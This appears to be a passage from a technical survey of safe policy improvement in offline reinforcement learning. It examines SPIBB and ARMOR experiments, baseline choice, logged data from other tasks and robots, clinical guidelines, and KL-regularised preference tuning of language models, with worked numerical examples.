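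SPIBB clearly outperformed the other methods in the worst 1% of runs with both kinds of log. Laroche and colleagues chose the competitors' settings by looking at the results, so poor tuning doesn't explain the lead. The best penalty was 0.003/√N for an action with N records, about 33,000 times smaller than the theory requires. The high-confidence method did best with a confidence level of only 10%.

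The change in the relaxed version arises because it may drop an uncertain action that looks bad. In the baseline's own log, the uncertain actions are mostly ones the baseline avoids, and these tend to be worse than average, so dropping them usually helps. In a random log, an action is rare only by chance, so its rarity does not suggest that it is bad.

The random logs also held more data per trajectory. If walls block the agent, a random walk takes about 107 steps on average to cross this board, compared with about 20 for the baseline. Ten random trajectories therefore contain an average of about 11 records per state-action pair, compared with about two for ten baseline trajectories. The extra data probably explains why ordinary optimisation became safer. It may also explain SPIBB's failures, because with an average of 11 records, many pairs pass a threshold of 5 or 10, and SPIBB can then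 change most of the policy based on about ten records per action.

Laroche and colleagues conclude that the assumption that the baseline collected the data "simply ensures" that the log contains the baseline's preferred trajectories. Their experiment supports this only for logs that cover the baseline's actions. A random policy takes each action a quarter of the time, so the log soon contains every action the baseline would take. They did not test a log like the one in the earlier two-step example, where SPIBB failed because the log contained only two records of the baseline's usual action.

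### ARMOR as a neural-network program

In theory, ARMOR searches all models that fit the log. The program of Bhardwaj and colleagues keeps a single model, a neural network that predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends, and adjusts it throughout training. Two critics estimate the value of the learned policy's actions. After training the model on the log for 100,000 steps, the program repeats the following four steps a million times:

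1. Draw 125 state-action pairs from the log and 125 from a store of simulated ones, and let the model predict what follows each.
2. Adjust the critics and the model to reduce L + β · (B + λ · misfit).
3. Adjust the policy to increase L, with a learning rate 1,000 times smaller.
4. Run the learned policy and the baseline in the model, starting from logged states, and add the resulting pairs to the store.

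L is the average of f(s, π) − f(s, π_ref), the critic's estimate of how much better the learned policy's action is than the baseline's. B is the critic's squared Bellman error in the model, and the misfit measures how badly the model predicts the logged data. Reducing L makes the critics undervalue the learned policy relative to the baseline. Reducing B then changes the model so that its predictions agree with the critics, while the misfit term keeps it close to the data. The model therefore becomes pessimistic about the learned policy without a separate search for the worst case. The policy is updated much more slowly, so the critics and the model can adjust to each change in it.

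Setting λ to zero removes the influence of the log on the model. Any departure from the baseline can then look harmful, so the policy should imitate the baseline. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on expert logs from three simulated robots. ARMOR scored 111.6, 108.1 and 93.9, almost the same as direct imitation, which scored 111.7, 108.5 and 94.7.

L equals the gain over the baseline only if the average runs over the states that the baseline visits in the model, as in the theory. The program also averages over logged states and starts its simulations from them, which Bhardwaj and colleagues describe as a heuristic to broaden coverage. In the earlier example with states Y and Z, averaging over logged states made a loss of 0.7 look like a gain of 0.1. ARMOR's simulations add states like Z to the average, but states like Y remain in it.

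### Starting from the baseline

The baseline is the natural starting point for training. This is easy when the baseline is a copy of the behaviour policy, because the training program can fit the learned policy to the log in the same way. An outside baseline, however, may be available only as a program that returns an action for any state.

One way to initialize the learned policy is to train it to imitate the baseline's actions in the logged states. The copy is then accurate in those states but may do anything elsewhere, including in unlogged states that the baseline's actions lead to. With this initialization, ARMOR matched the baseline on the Hopper, Walker2d and hammer tasks and fell far below it on others. The baselines were themselves neural networks, so a similar network could probably represent them. More likely, the learned policy started too far from the baseline and training did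 not bring it back.

Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore used a residual policy, which adds a learned correction to the baseline's action, as described earlier. If the baseline sets a motor to 0.30 and the correction is 0.05, the robot applies 0.35. Training can then start close to the baseline in every state. On the datasets where they compared the two starting points, only the residual policy consistently matched the baseline.

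When the baseline was a copy of the behaviour policy, the residual form lowered the score on all nine locomotion datasets, for example from 101.4 to 65.3 on one Hopper dataset. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the residual form a compromise for cases where the program can't start exactly at the baseline.

### Near-expert baselines and weaker logs

The main experiment, published in 2023, used 14 D4RL datasets. Six come from three simulated walking robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Each robot has one dataset collected by a half-trained policy ("medium") and one collected during the training that led up to that policy ("medium-replay"). The other eight come from a simulated hand that turns a pen, hammers a nail, opens a door or moves a ball. Each of these tasks has one dataset of human demonstrations and one that combines demonstrations with data from a policy that imitates them.

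For every task, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a baseline by imitating an expert log. ARMOR could query this baseline for actions, but the only log it could use was a weaker one. D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

Over a range of β, ARMOR was no worse than the baseline on all 14 datasets, counting overlapping confidence intervals as no worse. It was strictly better on five, where its whole interval was above the baseline's.

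On some tasks, discarding an expert baseline and relying only on the logged data would greatly reduce performance. ARMOR scored 1.9 on the hammer task when it had only the human log, while a policy trained to imitate the expert log scores about 126 in published comparisons. With the expert baseline, ARMOR stayed at or above the baseline's level and improved clearly on the hammer, door and ball tasks.

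### Random and hand-made baselines

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried two poor baselines on the six walking datasets. One imitates a log of random behaviour. The other sets each motor at random to the lowest or highest value in the data. They tested each baseline with ten values of β from 0.01 to 1,000, and the table shows the best score, with the baseline's own score in brackets. For comparison, the first two columns use a copy of the behaviour policy as the baseline.

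| Log | Copy of μ | Copy of μ, residual policy | Lowest-or-highest baseline | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 101.4 | 65.3 | 37.0 (1.2) | 40.8 (1.2) |
| Walker2d, medium | 90.7 | 79.0 | 55.9 (0.1) | 23.6 (0.0) |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 54.2 | 45.2 | 19.1 (−1.0) | 1.2 (−0.1) |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 97.1 | 68.4 | 79.5 (1.3) | 57.6 (1.2) |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 85.6 | 50.3 | 64.8 (0.1) | 16.6 (0.0) |
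| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 50.5 | 36.8 | 17.6 (−1.3) | 8.2 (−0.2) |

ARMOR beat the lowest-or-highest baseline in all 60 combinations of log and β. It beat the random baseline in 52, tied it in six, and fell below it in two, both on the medium HalfCheetah log and by at most 0.6 points.

These baselines can hardly walk, so a policy can't fall far below them. The poor baselines also lowered the scores. With a random baseline and the medium HalfCheetah log, the best score was 1.2, although a score of 54.2 is possible with the same log. The residual form explains only part of this gap, because it scored 45.2 when the baseline was a copy of μ.

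ARMOR's second theorem predicts such a loss, because its bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of well-covered policies grows as the log covers the baseline less well. The medium-replay logs include data from early training, when the robot moved almost at random, so they should cover the poor baselines better. ARMOR did better with the replay log in four of the six comparisons between a medium log and the matching replay log, even though the replay logs gave lower scores when the baseline was a copy of μ. This fits the theorem's prediction, but six comparisons are too few to confirm it.

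### How strong the evidence is

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a lenient test of safety. Suppose the baseline scores 100 and the learned policy 91, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±5 points. The intervals overlap, so the learned policy counts as no worse, but its score is significantly lower under a standard test of the difference.

The test is also easier to pass when the experiment is noisier. Bhardwaj and colleagues report four random seeds (training runs that differ only in their random numbers) in some places and eight in another. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin is about 16 points with four seeds and 8 with eight. The learned policy could then score up to 32 points below the baseline with four seeds, or 17 with eight, and still pass. In a test that matched the guarantee, the tolerated loss ζ would be set in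 advance, and the policy would pass only if the lower confidence bound on its score minus the baseline's were above −ζ.

By contrast, the criterion for a strict improvement is demanding, so five out of 14 may understate how often ARMOR improved on the baseline. A near-expert baseline also leaves little room for improvement and makes the test of safety harder, since almost any change could do harm. Laroche and colleagues saw the same effect on randomly generated problems. Ordinary optimisation was safe with a poor baseline, but when the baseline was very good, only SPIBB was safe in the worst 1% of runs.

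A program that always returned the baseline would also get 14 out of 14, and a residual policy starts close to that solution. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the safety comes from the adversarial model and how much from starting at the baseline. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a version without adversarial training of the model, but only with a copy of μ as the baseline. It did "surprisingly well", scoring 100.4 on the medium Hopper log compared with 101.4 with adversarial training, although it was less stable on the more varied logs. Running this version with the expert baselines would help separate the two explanations.

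ARMOR's theorem allows failure for a small share of possible logs, but training with several seeds doesn't show how often an unlucky log would cause one. Each D4RL task has one fixed log, so the seeds only show how much the result depends on the network's random numbers. Laroche and colleagues drew a new log for every run, which is easy in a small gridworld.

It is also unclear how far outside the data the baselines were. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that the baseline beat ordinary offline learning on 12 of the 14 datasets, which is a rough sign that it was outside the data. But offline learning can also fail on a dataset that contains good behaviour, as both ATAC and ARMOR did on the human demonstrations of the ball task. Comparing the model's predictions with what happens when the baseline runs would measure coverage more directly.

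In every case, the log and the baseline come from the same robot and the same task. A mediocre Hopper log still contains data on how the leg responds to its motors, which also helps predict what an expert policy would do. The experiment therefore tests baselines that differ in skill from the behaviour policy, but not the case that motivates Bhardwaj and colleagues' method, in which the log records other activities.

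The six walking datasets are also fairly easy. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) describes these tasks as relatively simple and saturated. Its experiments on a wider range of tasks suggest that offline policies often fail because they meet new states when they run, even if they choose well in states like the logged ones. It also found that the rule for turning a value function into a policy often matters more than how the value function was learned. On one simulated cheetah task, policies made with two such rules scored 78 and 131 with the same method of learning values. Parts of a program that no theorem covers can therefore decide the result, as the choice of starting point did for ARMOR.

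Tuning is another common weakness of offline experiments. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses how researchers choose hyperparameters by running policies in the simulator without reporting that they did so. To their credit, Bhardwaj and colleagues show results for many values of β instead of only the best, but they acknowledge that the other hyperparameters still need tuning.

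### Tests since 2023

Most later experiments on safe policy improvement still use logs from the baseline, including those of Engelen and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues. The one-step simulation by Sawarni and colleagues, described earlier, is an exception because it separated the baseline from the rule that assigned treatments. They repeated each setting 100 times and varied the noise in the outcomes and the gap between the baseline and the best policy. Counting how often the method returned a worse policy tests safety more directly than checking whether intervals overlap. However, every treatment had a minimum probability, so none of the baseline's actions were missing from the data.

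Other work leaves the baseline unchanged and adjusts its choices while it runs. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) considers a policy that an organisation has approved and can't modify without a new review, although the objective has changed. The aim is to steer the policy towards the new objective while staying close to the approved behaviour. The paper calls this setting "less explored".

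*Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) tested a method of this kind on robot arms. One value function was trained offline on about 175,000 recorded episodes from two kinds of robot. At each step, an existing policy proposes several actions, and the value function scores them. The robot takes the best-scoring action or picks one at random, with higher probabilities for better scores. The method worked with five existing policies. None of them had collected those episodes, although their training data overlapped with the episodes.

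On a real robot arm, the average success rate of one of these policies rose from 24% to 44% over six tasks. The reported rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 attempts per task. If so, successes rose from 29 to 53 out of 120 attempts, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The evidence for single tasks is weaker. For example, the success rate for putting a slippery pepper in a pot rose from 15% to 35%, which would be an increase from three successes to seven.

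In simulation, the average success rate rose for all five policies, by between 1 and 16 percentage points. But success rates fell on some tasks. One policy's success rate at placing a spoon on a towel fell from 52% to 46%, and another's average over two tasks on a second robot fell from 17% to 14%.

The method has no guarantee against such losses. It can only choose among actions that the existing policy proposes, which limits how far it can depart from that policy at each step. With ten proposals, an action that the policy takes 1% of the time can be chosen at most about 10% of the time. However, small departures can add up over a long task. The value function also penalises actions unlike the logged ones, so the robot may avoid a good action that the existing policy would have taken. ARMOR's comparison with the baseline is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

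## Logged data from a different task: robotic manipulation and other cases

In ARMOR's benchmark tests, the log and the baseline came from the same task. But Bhardwaj and colleagues motivate the method with the example of a laboratory that has many recordings of a robot arm, none of which show the task the laboratory now wants the arm to do.

Suppose the logged data show a robot arm opening drawers, but the laboratory wants it to put a cup on a shelf. The reward is 1 if the cup is standing on the shelf at the end of an attempt and 0 otherwise. The baseline π_ref is a controller the laboratory already has for this task, either an engineer's script or a network that imitates demonstrations from elsewhere. The behaviour policy μ only opens drawers, so its return on the cup task is J(μ) = 0. Any policy, even one that never moves the arm, therefore satisfies a guarantee of doing no worse than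 μ.

### What drawer logs can supply

| What the cup task requires | What the drawer log contains |
|---|---|
| How the arm responds to its motors | Plenty of records, mostly near the drawers |
| Reaching for an object and gripping it | Partly: the arm approaches and grips handles |
| How a cup slips, tips or comes to rest | Nothing |
| States that the baseline reaches, such as holding a cup above the shelf | Nothing |
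| Which outcomes count as success | Nothing: any recorded rewards are for opening drawers |

The arm obeys the same physics in both tasks. If the model class treats the arm separately from the objects, the data from the drawer task also help predict how the baseline will move an empty gripper towards the cup. Once the fingers touch the cup, the predictions depend on the assumptions built into the model class.

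Such a log can still support a limited improvement. Suppose the baseline gets the gripper into position around the cup 80% of the time, and then completes the task with an unknown probability u. A new policy gets into the same position 95% of the time and copies the baseline from there. Its gain is 0.15u, which is between 0 and 0.15. In the earlier two-step example, the unknown reward was added to both returns and cancelled. Here the unknown u multiplies the difference in how often the two policies reach the position. The worst-case gain is therefore zero, since the baseline might always drop the cup as far as the log shows. Relative pessimism allows the change but doesn't rank it above the baseline. If the laboratory has run the baseline often enough to know that it succeeds 60% of the time, u = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the guaranteed gain is about 0.11.

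This depends on the two policies reaching the same position. If the new policy arrives with the gripper at another angle, it completes the task with a different unknown probability v. The difference in return is then 0.95v − 0.8u, which could be as low as −0.8.

### Rewards for the new task

Without any information about the new task's rewards, no method can guarantee a gain over the baseline. If a policy's occupancy differs from the baseline's, the policy visits some state-action pairs less often than the baseline does. A reward function that is positive on those pairs and zero elsewhere is consistent with the log, and under it the policy does worse than the baseline, so the policy's worst-case gain is negative.

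Reward relabelling keeps the logged states and actions but replaces each recorded reward with the one the new task would have given. *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a single log can serve many tasks this way.

Relabelling introduces no error if the reward is a known function of, for example, the cup's coordinates. ARMOR's safety proof still holds, because it doesn't depend on who chose the logged actions or why. In the cup example, the relabelled drawer records would all have a reward of 0. The known function is useful mainly because it also gives the rewards of states outside the log.

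Often nobody can write down the reward function, so a network has to learn it from labelled examples. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates a reward function from the labelled part of a log and applies it to the rest. The guarantee assumes that the version space contains the true environment, and errors in the learned reward function can break this assumption. Suppose the learned function labels a cup held just above the shelf as a success. A policy that holds the cup there and never lets go then appears to succeed every time, compared with 60% for the baseline, so it seems to gain 0.4 when it actually loses 0.6. To keep the guarantee, the version space must include every reward function that fits the labelled examples reasonably well. ARMOR can do this because its models predict both rewards and next states.

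The simplest option is to give every record from another task a reward of 0. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that this often works well, because the benefit of more data can outweigh the bias in the rewards. The rewards are unbiased if those records contain no successes at the new task.

If the records labelled 0 do contain successes, those labels are riskier for a comparison with a baseline than for learning in general. They make every policy that relies on those records look worse, including the baseline, and underestimating the baseline can let a worse policy pass, as with importance weighting. In ARMOR with V_max = 1, each success labelled 0 adds 1 to the misfit of the true environment. With α = 9.9, as in the earlier drug example, ten such records could exclude the true environment if another model predicts zero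 reward for them and fits the other records equally well.

### Learning from earlier tasks

In *COG*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm to take an object out of a drawer. They had 300,000 transitions of this task, with rewards, in which the drawer was always open at the start. Another 1.5 million transitions came from scripts that opened and closed drawers and moved objects around, partly at random. The scripts succeeded at opening and closing drawers 40% to 50% of the time and never touched the object in the drawer. Singh and colleagues gave these 1.5 million transitions a reward of 0 and trained on both datasets with conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data.

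Both logs include open drawers. Suppose γ = 0.95 and removing the object from an open drawer takes ten steps. An open drawer then has a value of 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If a script in the other log opened a closed drawer in ten steps, the usual update propagates this value back, giving the closed drawer a value of about 0.36. The algorithm therefore learns to open the drawer first, although no logged episode shows both the drawer being opened and the object being removed.

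| Situation at the start | Task log only | Both logs | Imitating both logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 98% | 98% | 63% |
| Drawer closed | 0% | 68% | 23% |
| Open upper drawer in the way | 0% | 78% | 34% |
| Object in front of the drawer | 0% | 76% | 22% |

On a real arm, the policy succeeded in seven of eight attempts with the drawer closed. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 47% to nearly 100%.

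Singh and colleagues had no separate baseline. The closest equivalent is the policy trained on the task log alone. The first row of the table shows no loss relative to that policy, but this is an empirical result without a guarantee. The cup example is also harder than COG's setting, because COG's task log contained many rewarded successes. With only drawer records, all labelled 0, every estimated value would be zero.

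Adding data from other tasks can also lower performance. *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) trained a simulated walking robot to jump. With 5,000 expert transitions of jumping, the robot reached a return of 1,575. Adding about 141,000 transitions of running, correctly relabelled with the reward for jumping, reduced the return to 885. In another set of logs, with mediocre data for each task, sharing all of it across tasks raised the average return from 285 to 748.

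They attribute the loss to a change in the behaviour policy. Suppose a log has 50 records of some state, all with the action that suits the new task, and another task adds 450 records of the same state with a different action. The behaviour policy of the combined log then appears to take the suitable action only 10% of the time. Many offline methods keep the learned policy close to the logged actions, so they pull it towards the other task. This happens even if the relabelled rewards are perfectly accurate.

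Their remedy is to share a transition only if its estimated value for the new task, after a deduction for uncertainty, is high compared with the new task's own data. They prove a safe policy improvement bound for an idealised version of this rule. This is still a weak guarantee, because the baseline is the policy that collected the new task's own data. The practical algorithm only approximates the idealised rule, which is too hard to compute. For the laboratory with no cup data, this baseline doesn't exist, and the theorem doesn't apply to the scripted controller.

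In ten simulated manipulation tasks with camera images, the average success rate was 60.8% without sharing, 66.4% with all data shared and 74.8% with selective sharing. The margins of error are six to eight points, so it is uncertain whether selective sharing is better than full sharing. Most of the gain came from lifting objects. Success at lifting a banana rose from 20% to 53%, while success at placing an object on a plate stayed at about 86%.

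### Data from other robots

Yu and colleagues assume that all tasks share the same transitions and note that their method can't handle changes in dynamics. This assumption fails when the log comes from other robots. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (Abe, Osa and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 16 simulated walking robots. Each robot's data came from training its own policy. The experiment concerns locomotion, so it is only indirect evidence about robot arms.

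With expert data, one network trained on all the robots did as well as separate networks, with average scores of 63.4 and 63.3. The results were very different when 70% of the data came from early training, before the robots could walk well:

| Robot | Trained alone | Trained on all robots' data |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 (four legs) | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Badger (four legs) | 16.0 | 40.5 |
| Unitree H1 (two legs) | 54.5 | 6.0 |
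| Unitree G1 (two legs) | 78.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of all 16 | 39.4 | 37.6 |

Pooling the robots' data hardly changed average performance, but it made one robot perform nearly four times as well and left another almost unable to walk. Abe and colleagues attribute the declines to conflicts between robots, in which an update that helps one makes another worse. Nine of the 16 robots have four legs, so these conflicts tend to hurt the two-legged ones. Updating the network separately for groups of similar robots improved performance by up to 39.8%.

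Training on pooled data does not guarantee that a robot will perform at least as well as it would with only its own data, and the H1 and G1 clearly performed worse. An engineer with a working G1 policy would need to treat that policy as the baseline and compare the pooled policy against it. Abe and colleagues could run every policy in a simulator, but an offline user would need another way to detect the drop in performance.

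### Improving pretrained robot policies

Many laboratories now start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that converts camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model a laboratory already uses is the natural baseline for any improved version.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence improves such a model. The company first trains it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots. The robot then attempts a particular task, sometimes with a person stepping in to correct it, and the company retrains the model on all the data so far. A second network learns to predict how well an episode will turn out. The company gives a positive label to actions that led to a better outlook than expected, and the robot later runs the model with the label set to positive.

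The method has an improvement guarantee with a short proof. Let A(s, a) be the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than μ's average action in state s if μ acts afterwards. The new policy raises the probability of actions with a high advantage and lowers that of the others. If μ chooses equally between actions with advantages of +0.1 and −0.1, for example, and the new policy chooses the better one 75% of the time, its average advantage is 0.05. In every state this average is at least zero, and the performance difference lemma adds the averages up:

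J(π̂) − J(μ) = (1/(1 − γ)) · E_π̂[ A(s, a) ] ≥ 0

The same argument would work for any baseline whose advantages were known. But Amin and colleagues learn the advantages from how the logged episodes ended, so they get the advantages of the mixture of policies that produced the log (π_ref in their notation, μ here). The proof also assumes exact advantages, whereas the network only estimates them.

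A mixture can be much worse than the policy in use. Suppose half the episodes come from an early version of the model that succeeds 40% of the time, and half from the current version, which succeeds 80% of the time. The mixture succeeds 60% of the time. A new version that succeeds 65% of the time would satisfy the guarantee but be clearly worse than the current version. Whether the new version beats the current one therefore has to be measured. In measurements on some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

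Other methods leave the pretrained model unchanged and learn a small correction to its actions, as the residual policy does in ARMOR's experiments. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Find Something You Can't Do*, using the π0.5 model and a real arm that handled cubes, a drawer and a mug. They first adapted the model to eight tasks with 400 human demonstrations, then froze it as the baseline. The correction starts at zero, and the robot applies it only if a learned critic rates the corrected action higher than the baseline's action by more than a set threshold.

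The average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. This covers 800 attempts (five training runs, with 20 attempts at each of the eight tasks), so chance is not a plausible explanation. The improvement was much smaller without the critic's check. However, the check is weaker than the safety tests described earlier. It averages ten value estimates and ignores their uncertainty, so a correction whose value the critic overestimates will pass. The average success rate can also rise while performance on one task falls. Fang and colleagues measured an improvement over the baseline but did not prove that their method can't perform worse than it.

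Their data also covered the baseline far better than drawer records would cover a cup controller, because the baseline imitates the demonstrations in the log and the robot added its own practice. In one typical run, it made 456 attempts in six hours. This practice supplies the contact states that a log from another task lacks, but the method is then no longer purely offline. The rewards came from a vision-language model that compared pictures taken before and after each attempt. Its judgments matched those of human judges on all 100 test pairs, though the true error rate could still be up to about 3%.

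*Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) trains corrections in a simulator because training them on a real robot is costly and raises safety concerns. It replays the human demonstrations in the simulator to train a second model, so that it can train the correction on top of behaviour similar to the real model's. *VLaRL* (2026) also trains the correction entirely in simulation, but bases it on the frozen model's internal representation of images and instructions. In both, the frozen model is the baseline and the simulator generates the missing contact states.

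A simulator is a single model of the environment, so the correction is assured to do no harm only if the simulated cup slips and tips like a real one. Under relative pessimism, the correction would instead have to help in every simulator consistent with the robot's records, for example across a range of friction values.

### A clinical guideline and many doctors

In medicine, the logged doctors were usually treating the same condition as the new policy, so improving on their average result has some value, but it may not be enough. If 70% of logged patients survive and the guideline would save 74%, a policy that saves 71% satisfies the weak guarantee of improving on the logged doctors, but a hospital that already follows the guideline would save fewer patients by switching to it.

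Xie and colleagues mention rule-based systems for diagnosis as typical baselines. A clinical guideline is often less definite than such a system. It may include an instruction to "consider" a drug when the dose of another exceeds a certain level, whereas ARMOR requires an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The hospital has to fill these gaps, and the guarantee then applies only to the hospital's version of the guideline.

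The log combines decisions by many doctors, and how well it covers the guideline depends on whether each patient keeps the same doctor. Suppose half the doctors always follow the guideline, the other half never do, and each patient needs ten decisions. If one doctor makes all ten, half the patients get the guideline treatment from start to finish. If a doctor is chosen at random for each decision, only one patient in 1,024 does. Half of all decisions follow the guideline in both cases, so that proportion alone isn't enough to judge how well the log covers it.

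Treating the doctors as a single policy can also distort the estimate. If one doctor makes all of a patient's treatment decisions and follows the guideline throughout, the correct importance weight is 2, but multiplying the pooled probabilities gives 1,024. Even with the correct weights, unrecorded differences can bias the estimate, for example if doctors who follow guidelines work in better-staffed hospitals.

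### Preference data from other language models

Developers often tune a language model on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The baseline is the reference model, usually the language model before this training. Other models may have written the answers that people compared.

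*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in this general form, with each pair coming from two behaviour policies, μ₀ and μ₁. The probability that people prefer one answer to the other depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. With the usual logistic formula, a difference of 1 means that people choose the better answer about 73% of the time. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any preference, so the data can't determine the absolute level of reward. This doesn't affect comparisons between a new model and the reference, because the constant cancels.

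Mandal and colleagues also allow for a share ε of false or manipulated comparisons. They keep a set of plausible reward functions and choose a policy pessimistically over that set. They bound how far this policy can fall short of a target policy, and the bound is less sensitive to bad data when coverage is better. It grows almost in proportion to ε with good coverage in every direction, and with the square root or fourth root of ε under weaker conditions. To apply such a bound to the reference model, a developer would have to take that model as the target and check that the compared answers cover its outputs.

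Tuning methods usually also keep the new model near the reference. They maximise

E_π[ r̂ ] − η · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r̂ is the learned reward, KL is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and η sets the strength of the penalty. Amin and colleagues give the solution for a general form of this problem. For a language model that writes one answer y, it is

π̂(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r̂(y) / η )

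Suppose the reference model gives answer A, with a true reward of 0.7, 90% of the time and answer B, with a true reward of 0.3, 10% of the time. The models that supplied the preference data never produced anything like B, so the reward model has to extrapolate. It scores A correctly at 0.7 but scores B at 0.9.

| Policy | Probability of B | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
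| Tuned with η = 1 | 12% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Tuned with η = 0.1 | 45% | 0.79 | 0.52 |

Tuning never lowers the learned reward, because the reference is one of the candidates and has no penalty. It can lower the true reward, as it does in both cases here, but the penalty limits the drop. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the true reward can't fall by more than √(KL/2), which is about 0.03 for η = 1 and 0.45 for η = 0.1. This limit doesn't depend on the preference data, so it holds even when those data don't cover the reference model's answers.

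In practice, the limit of √(KL/2) is often too loose to be useful. The KL of a whole answer is the sum of the average contributions of its words or word fragments. If there are 200 of them and they contribute 0.01 each on average, the KL is 2 and the limit is 1, which is the whole range of the reward. Staying near the reference therefore guarantees safe policy improvement only to within this limit, which is small only if the model has hardly changed.

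If the reward of B could be anything from 0 to 1, relative pessimism would keep the reference model's proportions, for the same reason that it returned whatever baseline it was given in the chain example.

In the language-model case, unlike the robot's, the transitions are known exactly because writing a word just adds it to the text. Only the rewards are uncertain. The missing data are also easier to get, because developers can sample answers from the reference model itself and ask people to compare them. Those comparisons would soon show that B is worse than A.
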